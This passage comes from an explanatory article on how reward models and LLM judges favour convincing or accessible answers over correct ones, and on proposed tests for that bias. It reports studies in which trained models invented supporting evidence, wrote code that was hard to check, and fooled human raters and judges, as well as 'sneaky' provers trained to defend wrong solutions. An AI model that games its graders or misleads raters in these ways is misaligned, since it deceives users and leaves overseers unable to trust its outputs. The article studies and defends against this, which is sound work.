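| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, although the models' accuracy barely changed. On the reading task with the first reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

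Wen and colleagues read the answers and the raters' comments to find out why. Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. In one case it made up quotations containing economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained model also argued more consistently for its wrong choice, while the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

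The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than the original model's, so raters found the logic harder to follow and relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its simpler structure made the error easy to find.

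A grader that checks only a few results can make a model's code less accessible rather than more, because it gives the model no reason to write clearly. Unclear code can also hide errors from people. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that training on true correctness improved accuracy, and that the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

### Problems with the reading experiment

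Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to choose the right answer.

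Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, showing the full passage to both models. They also used a newer model and asked it to reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall.

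They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the corrected model's errors would mislead people. They also did not retrain the programming model, but found that its training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might have led the model to write dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became hard to read.

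Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long text. That is a reasonable description of some graders. But a model that can't see the evidence either has no way to become more accurate, so persuasion is one of the few ways left to earn a higher reward. The original study is therefore better evidence of what can happen when neither the grader nor the model can check an answer than of what usually happens in training.

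### Wrong answers that convince other models

Newer work has found a similar problem with LLM judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The model was told to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of errors to study.

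After two rounds of this, the model accepted 94% of its own answers to new questions, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy did not grow, so the judge's verdicts probably caused the earlier growth.

Judges built on other models also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training. Even a panel that required judges from three model families to agree accepted 55% of them, so the model had evidently learned more than how to exploit a quirk of its own judgment. A more capable judge may limit the damage, since in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) training fooled judges less deeply if they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a model more than three times the size of Zhou's still accepted 77% of the wrong answers.

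Zhou also derived a limit on how far a judge can overstate a model's accuracy. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so it overstates accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am

The judge overstates accuracy most when it accepts every answer (f = 1 and m = 0), and the overstatement then equals the model's error rate, 1 − a. At 20% accuracy, the overstatement can reach 80 percentage points, and it was 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by 9 points. Misleading a judge is therefore mainly a danger on questions that the model often gets wrong.

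These convincing errors appeared on new questions, whereas the wrong answers in Yue and Vance's experiments mostly did not carry over. This may be because Yue and Vance's models answered in only a few words, which left no room for an argument. A model may be able to reuse a way of making a wrong solution look sound, unlike a false capital, which applies to only one country. Zhou found that the accepted errors were neatly structured and often shorter than before, so padding does not explain why the grader accepted them.

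After this training, the model presented wrong answers in a way that made them harder to detect. This is the opposite honesty problem from the refusals about former capitals, where the model said it did not know when it could have answered correctly. A reader who takes a clear, coherent solution as a sign of correctness would be worse off, even though the model makes about as many errors as before.

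A judge told only to recompute the solution accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. It could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, so it had been failing to use that ability.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if it can solve the problem. On programming tasks, this helped larger judges but made the smallest one overstate success slightly more, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own would also reject any correct answer it couldn't find itself. If the model being trained earned points for abstaining, it might learn to withhold correct answers to questions the judge can't solve.

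## When the easier answer is the better one

A grader can be right to prefer an accessible answer, because the reader may need one they can understand and use, or check for errors. The preference is a mistake only if the grader judges an answer true because it is easy to follow, as raters who can't check the facts tend to do.

The turning answer about the wing is better for a child than the circulation answer, and the child can test it by tilting a hand in the wind. The equal-transit answer is just as easy to follow, but it is false. A grader that prefers it to the circulation answer is rewarding ease of reading over correctness.

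### What readers gain from simpler text

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) gave 4,563 people difficult texts in their original form, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini, or in both. Readers of the original texts answered 44.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles and 3.8 for texts on aerospace and computer science. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so a rewrite that dropped the relevant facts would have lowered the score.

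Simplification also made readers more confident, even in some subjects where their accuracy didn't clearly improve, so some of that confidence may have been unwarranted. The study excluded people with a background in the subject, so it can't show whether specialists would benefit.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A prover–verifier game trains one model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover's role was always to defend the answer "yes". The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the most convincing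 spot it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

The game is meant to produce a checking rule that is complete and sound. The rule is complete if every correct answer has some argument that convinces the verifier, so a false rejection breaks completeness. It is sound if no argument for a wrong answer convinces the verifier, so a false acceptance breaks soundness.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best to send uninformative ones. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, its best choice is a complete and sound rule, provided one exists.

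Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used grade-school math problems with known answers, a prover from the GPT-4 family, and verifiers that were mostly far smaller, typically trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Each round had four steps.

1. The researchers collected solutions, half of them correct, and trained the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
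2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and had it write several solutions to each problem.
3. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it scored highly.
4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again with fresh copies of both models.

The reward that worked best depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the prover's attempts at that problem. If v is 0.8, the helpful prover gains 0.8 points for a correct solution and loses 0.8 for a wrong one. If v is zero or less, the prover loses 1 point even if the solution is correct. By design, the game penalizes correct solutions that the verifier scores at or below that average, sometimes more than it penalizes wrong ones.

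Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so obviously in style that the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a study in which 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments of solutions, with 45 seconds for each. The study compared the game with training that rewarded only correct final answers. Under that training, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimized ones. After the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting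 model.

Checkable solutions weren't necessarily shorter. For a problem about a father's age, the starting model wrote two lines of arithmetic. After five rounds, the helpful prover wrote out where each number came from.

Training with the game raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They studied one set of fairly easy problems, and the method needs known answers for training.

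The reward for correctness seems essential. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary training on a reward model, people's accuracy did not improve significantly over the rounds. However, this was a pilot with ten people, and the researchers caution that practice or fatigue may have affected the judgments.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

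The legibility tax may arise because the prover works out the answer in the same text that it writes for the verifier, so having to keep the text simple can get in the way of solving the problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use separate models for solving and explaining. They first train a solver only to be correct, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a weaker verifier.

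The translator loses points if its final answer differs from the solver's or if its text is less convincing than its other attempts. It gains points for convincing text only if the solver's answer is right. The researchers also train a sneaky translator to defend wrong answers, so the verifier learns to reject them.

The table compares the two studies. The figures for Kirchner and colleagues' accuracy are the approximate ones that Kim and Lee give.

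| Training | Accuracy, Kirchner and colleagues | People's checking, Kirchner and colleagues | Accuracy, Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not given | accurate | 9.6% |
| Correctness only | 80% | nearly twice as many errors | 57.0% |
| Prover–verifier game | 60% | about as accurate as at the start | 22.3% |
| Solver, then translator | not tested | not tested | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check its solutions. They report that the text generally became shorter and more structured. They also report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The models were small and old. The prover in the ordinary game also had to write its solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could explain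 part of its low accuracy.

This method can reward accessible answers without penalizing difficult ones. The solver's grade depends only on the answer key, so a correct solution never loses points for being hard to read. Ease of checking matters only for the translation. The translation may use an argument that was not in the solver's reasoning, but that does no harm if the reader only needs to know whether the answer is right.

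### Whether reward models favor checkable reasoning

If reward models preferred accessible text because it is easier to check, they should give higher scores to reasoning that a weaker model can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this with the written reasoning of 12 models. They cut the reasoning off at many points, gave each partial text to two small models, and recorded how often the small models finished the problem correctly.

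On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, reward-model scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped a weaker reader, with correlations between −0.09 and +0.02. Reward models are usually trained on finished answers, so their scores for finished answers might follow a different pattern.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of the 12 on this measure. Reasoning that helped the small models tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.68), so a grader that rewards brevity could make reasoning harder to check.

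### Correct answers with no short check

Some correct answers can't be put in a form that a weak checker can verify quickly. In the image task, one pair of coordinates proves that a plus sign is present, but no single location proves that it's absent. The game handles this by treating "no" as the answer unless the prover shows otherwise. Most questions have no such default, so a grader that rewards only checkable answers will favor those with short proofs.

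Answers that depend on specialist facts have a similar problem, because a weak checker can redo a calculation but can't work out an experimental result it doesn't know. Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In mathematics, their warnings of errors were more reliable when the reasoning came from a model that scored well on the first measure. For graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

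Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words. They also found that using a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. They suspect that such a small model may be unable to check the solutions.

In these cases, the game's reward could make the prover less accurate. If the verifier scores the wrong solutions to a problem higher than the correct ones, each correct solution can lose a full point while some wrong ones lose less. A low score from a checker that can't follow a solution is not evidence that the solution is wrong, so the developer could send it to a stronger checker or leave it out of training. A model that gives such an answer to a user can also say that it is hard to verify, which is more honest than giving a simple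 argument that doesn't support it.

### Comparing only correct proofs

A grader can reward accessibility without mistaking it for correctness if it checks correctness first. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* with ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems. They compare two models' proofs on five qualities, but only if both proofs reach the right answer and justify it completely.

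- **Conciseness:** A language model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the measure is the original word count divided by the new one. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5, the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **Computational ease:** An LLM judge picks the proof that relies less on heavy calculation.
- **Cognitive simplicity:** The judge picks the proof whose argument is easier to follow.
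- **Diversity:** The measure is how many different methods a model uses over several attempts, and how evenly it uses them.
- **Adaptivity:** The measure is how often a model can solve a problem by a method that the user requests.

The judge agreed with people on 82.1% of comparisons for computational ease and 85.3% for cognitive simplicity, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Petrov and colleagues then removed the correctness requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93.4% of the problems and Step 3.5 Flash solved 34.3%. Among correct proofs, the two models' ratings for computational ease imply that the judge would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's proof 76% of the time, but this falls to 35% when wrong proofs are included. Many of Step 3.5 Flash's wrong proofs were high-level arguments that avoided the calculations because they skipped the hard part. A grader that rewards simplicity before checking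 correctness would favor such proofs.

Asking for a more accessible proof can also make it wrong or incomplete, especially if the model is told to be very brief. In a test of 11 models, asking for proofs that were easier to follow lowered the median model's accuracy by only 1.8 points. A strong instruction to be brief lowered it by 10.9 points, and by 31.7 for the worst-affected model, because models left out essential steps.

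### Answers for a child and an engineer

Petrov and colleagues consider adaptivity the only one of the five qualities where more is always better. An expert may want a short proof and fill in the missing steps, while a beginner needs to see them. They note that a sixth-grader can't be expected to follow a geometry proof that uses complex numbers.

Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007) reviews evidence that the best way to teach something depends on what the learner already knows. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Beginners learned about half a standard deviation more with a lot of support, while experts did better with less support.

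The same seems true of written explanations. *Beyond the Distributed Practice Effect* cites studies in which texts with clearer links between ideas helped students who knew little about the subject, while students who knew more understood the less connected versions better. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites a study in which a long explanation of an equation did not help advanced students because they could understand the equation without it.

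The explanation that a wing produces lift by turning air downward is therefore better for the child, but an engineer who has to calculate the lift needs the explanation based on circulation. A long introduction to circulation might only get in the engineer's way.

A reward model with no information about who is asking will learn its average rater's preference. Suppose lay raters choose the turning answer 80% of the time and engineers choose the circulation answer 80% of the time. If one rater in ten is an engineer, the turning answer wins 74% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it an advantage of about 1.0 points. Ratings from engineers alone would give the circulation answer an advantage of 1.4 points.

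The raters in this example made no mistakes, but the reward model will still penalize the better answer whenever an engineer asks. To avoid this, the question or the grading instructions must identify the reader, and the training data must include enough ratings from each kind of reader. The equal-transit answer is wrong, so it should score below a correct answer no matter who asks.

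## How to test a grader for this bias

A grader that picks a plain wrong answer over a technical correct one may favor plain writing, or it may be bad at spotting errors. To tell which, a tester also has to give it the reverse choice, between a technical wrong answer and a plain correct one. A grader that is only bad at spotting errors will get both choices wrong about equally often. A grader biased towards accessible text will make more mistakes when the wrong answer is the plain one.

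The four-cell test below is a new proposal based on this comparison. It combines methods that researchers have used separately, and it has no results yet.

### Four answers to each question

For each question, specialists write a correct answer and a wrong one, each in an accessible and a difficult version. For example, an engineering student might ask how to calculate the lift on each meter of a long wing.

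| | Accessible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "If air flows steadily and smoothly past a long wing, multiply the oncoming air's density by its speed and by the circulation, which is what you get by adding up the flow along a loop around the wing." | "For steady, unseparated, two-dimensional flow, lift per unit span is ρVΓ, where ρ is freestream density, V freestream speed and Γ the circulation, the line integral of velocity around a closed contour enclosing the airfoil section." |
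| Wrong | The same, but with "the square of its speed" | The same, but with ρV²Γ |

The wrong formula includes one factor of speed too many, because circulation already grows with speed. The mistake is easy to make because the lift on a wing held at a fixed angle does grow with the square of the speed. Both wrong answers contain this one mistake, and all four answers state the same conditions.

The difficult versions here differ from the accessible ones mainly in vocabulary and notation. Graders treat other sources of difficulty differently, so each source needs its own set of four answers. To test expressed doubt, for example, the difficult versions would add a hedge and change nothing else.

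### Two measures

An LLM judge compares the answers in pairs, while a reward model scores all four. The simpler measure uses only the correct answers:

accessibility preference = share of questions on which correct-accessible beats correct-difficult

The ideal rate may differ from 50%, because the accessible version may serve the reader better. Bharadwaj and colleagues judge a grader's rate by how close it is to the rate for human judges, and a tester can do the same by collecting votes from the intended readers.

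The key measure uses the comparisons in which one answer is wrong:

accessibility bias = share of questions on which wrong-accessible beats correct-difficult − share on which wrong-difficult beats correct-accessible

Suppose again that correctness adds 1.7 points to an answer's reward and accessibility adds 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain wrong answer beats the technical correct one 23% of the time, and the technical wrong answer beats the plain correct one 10% of the time. The bias is the difference, 13 percentage points. Without the accessibility bonus, both figures would be 15% and the bias would be zero. The bias would also be zero for a grader that chose at random, since both figures would be 50%.

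The same bonus causes fewer errors in a grader that rewards correctness more. If correctness added 4 points, the two error rates would be 2.9% and 1.1%, a bias of only 1.8 percentage points. The bias therefore measures the extra wrong choices the preference causes, which is usually what a developer needs to know, rather than the strength of the preference.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge grades answers to 400 questions. On 120 of them it prefers the plain wrong answer to the technical correct one, and on 80 it prefers the technical wrong answer to the plain correct one. The error rates are 30% and 20%, so the bias toward plain answers is 10 percentage points.

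Because both rates come from the same questions, the right significance test is a paired one, McNemar's test. It uses only the questions on which the judge made exactly one of the two errors. An unbiased judge would be equally likely to make either error on such a question, as in a coin toss. If the judge never made both errors on one question,

z = (120 − 80) / √(120 + 80) = 2.83

An unbiased judge would produce a gap this large in either direction about once in 200 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about 3 to 17 points.

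If the judge made both errors on some questions, z would be higher. If there were 30 such questions, excluding them would leave counts of 90 and 50, and z would be 3.4. The judge evidently favored the false claim in either style on those 30 questions, so they don't show which style it favors.

A developer who tested only correct answers could easily miss this bias. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, error rates of 30% and 20% imply bonuses of about 0.27 points for accessibility and 1.12 for correctness. A judge with those bonuses would choose the accessible version of a correct answer just 57% of the time, which looks harmless. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes the same bonuses for every question.

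Smaller biases take many more questions to detect. With the same total error rate, a bias of 5 points would require 1,600 questions to reach the same z.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Simplifying an answer can make it wrong. Without the word "smoothly", the accessible correct answer above would also cover a stalled wing, where the air has separated from the surface and the formula fails. A grader's preference for the technical version would then be justified. Experts therefore need to check that each simplified answer keeps every necessary qualification.

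Testers should also check that the difficult answers are well written. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, they first set a quality standard. Every unpredictable story had to score at least 3 out of 5 for coherence, with a median of at least 4, from two readers who did not know which stories were which. The stories did not meet this standard, so Nik Khah and Bahreini never showed them to a judge. A four-cell test should use the same kind of check to drop poorly written answers before any grader sees them.

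The technical language in difficult answers also has to be necessary, because readers are right to dislike jargon that adds nothing. Specialists can check each term and replace it if a common word would express the same meaning equally well.

The four answers about the wing are each 36 to 41 words long. If the accessible versions were much longer, a preference for length would look like a preference for accessibility. Plain explanations often need more words, so exact matching isn't always possible. Nik Khah and Bahreini allowed the longer story in a pair to be up to 1.25 times as long as the shorter one, and that limit would be reasonable here too.

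A tester should specify the reader in both the question and the grading instructions, and can then run the same questions twice, once for a beginner and once for an engineer. The grader's accessibility preference should change with the reader, but its accessibility bias should stay near zero in both runs.

Finally, an LLM judge should see each pair in both orders, since many judges favor answers in a particular position. In one of Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests, swapping two stories changed a judge's probability of choosing a given story by 37 percentage points on average. The simplest rule is to count an error only if the judge makes it in both orders, and to report separately how often swapping the order changes its verdict.

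### Rewriting twice

Specialists' time is expensive, so a tester will probably want a language model to write some of the versions. But language models often change more than they are told to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly these extra changes can mislead a tester.

In one experiment, researchers misspelled 30% of the words in film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the openings so that the reviews no longer did. A reward model gave one of the misspelled reviews −7.6 points and the rewritten version −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, so the higher score doesn't show that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

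The remedy is to rewrite the review again. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The two rewritten versions differ in their opening and both have correct spelling, so comparing them correctly shows that the vowel has no effect. RATE estimates the effect of any property this way:

effect = average of [score of rewritten answer with the property − score of rewritten answer without it]

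The original answer determines the order of the rewrites, but its score isn't used in the calculation. As the researchers misspelled more of the words, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In a four-cell test, a language model would rewrite each accessible answer as a technical one, then rewrite that version as an accessible one. The grader would score only the two rewrites, which would both be in the same model's style. For half of the questions, the model would start with a technical answer instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote twice to build their jargon pairs, but they didn't include wrong answers.

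Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the property under test. The first condition is doubtful here. A model that simplifies a text may drop a qualification that it can't reliably restore when it rewrites the text in technical language. It may also correct the deliberate mistake in a wrong answer. Rewriting twice removes differences such as spelling and polish, but experts still have to check the content of the final versions.

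The method can change conclusions about real reward models. Comparing existing answers with and without a property gave much larger effects for length and complexity than RATE did. Reber and colleagues also examined the reward model that Park and colleagues had retrained to resist several biases. They suggest that its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the retraining may have introduced a penalty on complexity, which is the bias a four-cell test is meant to detect.

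### Checking that the grader can do the task

A grader that can't do the task will still produce scores, and a tester could mistake them for preferences. To guard against this, Nik Khah and Bahreini ran a competence check in which they showed each judge 60 pairs, each with a story and the same words in random order. To pass, the judge had to prefer the real story in at least 80% of pairs, and the lower end of a 95% confidence interval had to be above 50%. The second condition matters when there are few pairs, because 8 right out of 10 would meet the first condition but not the second.

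When the question was which story was "more creative", all five trained judges failed the check, while both untrained base models passed. One trained judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning unusual. Most of the other four tended to give the same letter whichever story came first. When the question was which story was "better", all seven judges passed, with scores from 88% to 100%. A tester should therefore run the check with the exact wording of the main test.

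Passing it is only a minimum requirement. Even when asked which story was better, the same judges preferred a story that matched the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. A four-cell test should add a similar check in which one answer is correct but responds to a different question.

The test should also report how often the grader picks the correct answer when both answers are accessible and when both are difficult. Otherwise, a low bias can hide poor accuracy. Suppose a grader scores the plain correct answer at 1.7 and the plain wrong one at 0, but can't evaluate technical writing and gives every technical answer 0.85. It then prefers a plain wrong answer to a technical correct one 30% of the time, and a technical wrong answer to a plain correct one equally often. The measured bias is zero, although the grader does no better than chance when both answers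 are technical. If it gave every technical answer 0 instead, the bias would be 35 points. The measured bias thus depends on the score a grader gives to answers it can't evaluate.

### Counting rejections by kind of question

The comparisons do not show whether a grader rejects correct answers outright. If the grader gives right-or-wrong verdicts, the tester should also have it mark each of the four answers on its own. A grader biased against difficulty would wrongly reject difficult correct answers more often than accessible correct ones.

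The tester should then count the false rejections separately for each kind of question, because an overall rate can hide a whole category of them, such as the former capitals that Yue and Vance's judge rejected. Suppose a judge rejects 20 of 400 correct technical answers, or 5%. If 15 of those rejections are among the 25 questions about fluid dynamics, the rate for that subject is 60%, and a model trained with this judge might learn to avoid it.

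Even a small group of questions can reveal a large problem. Yue and Vance's judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about former capitals, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 99% for the rejection rate. But a tester who examines dozens of small groups will find some that look bad by chance, so any suspicious group needs a second test with new questions.

### What existing benchmarks cover

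Three widely used benchmarks test whether graders prefer correct answers. One of them already has all four cells for length and formatting.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains correct and wrong answers, written by GPT-4o, to 1,327 questions about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

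The correct answer is the more elaborate one in the easy pairs and the plainer one in the hard pairs. Accuracy on easy pairs minus accuracy on hard pairs therefore measures bias toward elaborate answers, in the same way that the earlier measure captures bias toward accessible ones. The table gives this difference for four reward models.

| Reward model | Average | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Easy minus hard |
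|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM, Qwen2 7B | 64.9% | 90.7% | 34.5% | +56.2 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 64.8% | 57.5% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 66.9% | 87.6% | 42.4% | +45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 66.4% | 73.6% | 56.6% | +17.0 |

The first two models have almost the same average, but one strongly favors elaborate answers and the other leans towards plain ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report the Gemma results in *Patterning in Practice*. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on easy and hard pairs, then reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model. The gap shrank by 28 points, half because the model did better on hard pairs and half because it did worse on easy ones. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other material. Anyone who uses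 a four-cell test to correct a grader should set some questions aside for the final measurement.

RM-Bench does not vary technical vocabulary, reasoning or expressed doubt, and its concise answers are not necessarily difficult. On general-knowledge questions, the concise answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed plain-text answers average 351. Some readers would find the concise answers easier, and they probably leave out some information.

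*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 questions in six categories. In five, the grader has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, that have several equally correct answers. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

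The same rule would work for reward models in a test with four answers: one correct and one wrong in plain wording, and one of each in technical wording. Suppose the plain and technical correct answers score 4.0 and 3.4, and the wrong ones 3.1 and 2.5. Both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, but the 0.6-point gap between the correct answers is twice the gap between the technical correct answer and the plain wrong one. In training, a model would gain 0.9 points by correcting the mistake in a plain answer, but only 0.3 if it also made the wording technical. RewardBench 2 can't detect this, because the correct answers in its Ties subset differ in content ("red" or "green") and not in difficulty.

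For the benchmark's factual questions, Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and kept a label only when both models agreed. If both labeled a difficult but correct answer inaccurate, the benchmark could count it as wrong.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests LLM judges and reward models on harder questions. It has 350 pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and judges evaluate each pair in both orders (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and the other plausible but wrong (*FastGuide*, 2026). Using the same model reduces differences in style but does not control for them, and the benchmark does not record which answer is harder to follow.

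| Benchmark | Correct against wrong, with the style varied both ways | Two correct answers compared | Scores that show a preference for accessible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Yes, for length and formatting | Possible, but not part of the score | Only if elaborate answers count as accessible |
| RewardBench 2 | No | Yes, in Ties, with different content | None |
| JudgeBench | No | No | None |

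The best graders now do well on all three. The next table gives accuracy as a percentage. The first four rows come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which compares reward models with its own graders built on Qwen 3.5. The results for GPT-4o, a much older model, come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Grader | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, Qwen 3.5 27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
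| Skill-RM, Qwen 3.5 122B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

The Skywork Llama model averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, which leaves little room for a bias towards elaborate answers. Even if it were right on every other pair, its accuracy on hard pairs would have to be at least 78%, so the gap between hard pairs and the rest could not exceed 22 points. Yet in *One Bias After Another*, the same model usually scored a direct wrong answer in mathematics above a hedged correct one. A good RM-Bench score evidently does not rule out a strong bias involving a property that RM-Bench does not test.

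The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* covers three of the four combinations of length and correctness, leaving out long wrong solutions. It can show that expanding a correct solution makes a reward model less accurate, but not whether expanding a wrong solution would lower its score just as much.

### Finding out what triggers the bias

A four-cell test can show that a grader is biased without showing which feature of the text is responsible. In the answers about the wing, the cause could be the Greek letters, the unfamiliar words or the long noun phrases. If you ask a language model to explain the grader's choices, it will give plausible reasons, but they may be wrong.

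*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's preferences by editing the answers. A language model receives two answers, labeled by which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes a feature that could explain the difference. Another model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Requiring both guards against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits, since that would raise both scores.

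GPT-4o suggested explanations for the scores of one reward model, FsfairX, and 35.6% of the explanations passed. He et al. then trained a small model to favor the kinds of explanation that had passed earlier tests, and 48.4% of its explanations passed. Most of the plausible explanations therefore failed. Some of those that passed probably did so by luck, since about 25% would have passed if the scores had moved up or down at random.

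For another reward model, RM-Mistral, the explanations that survived included a preference for formal and technical-sounding language. One rewrite in this style changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". This preference is the opposite of a penalty on difficult wording, and it fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that other reward models chose jargon more often than people did.

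He and colleagues then retrained RM-Mistral on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the suspect features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of misleading answers rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain may have come from the additional training itself. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

In the worked example, a tester could apply this method to the 120 questions on which the plain wrong answer beat the technical correct one. To test whether symbols are responsible, the tester would replace the symbols in the correct answer with words and check whether it now wins. Separately, the tester would add symbols to the wrong answer and check whether it now loses. Neither change affects which answer is correct, so if the verdicts flip far more often than after rewrites that leave the symbols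 alone, the symbols are probably part of the cause.
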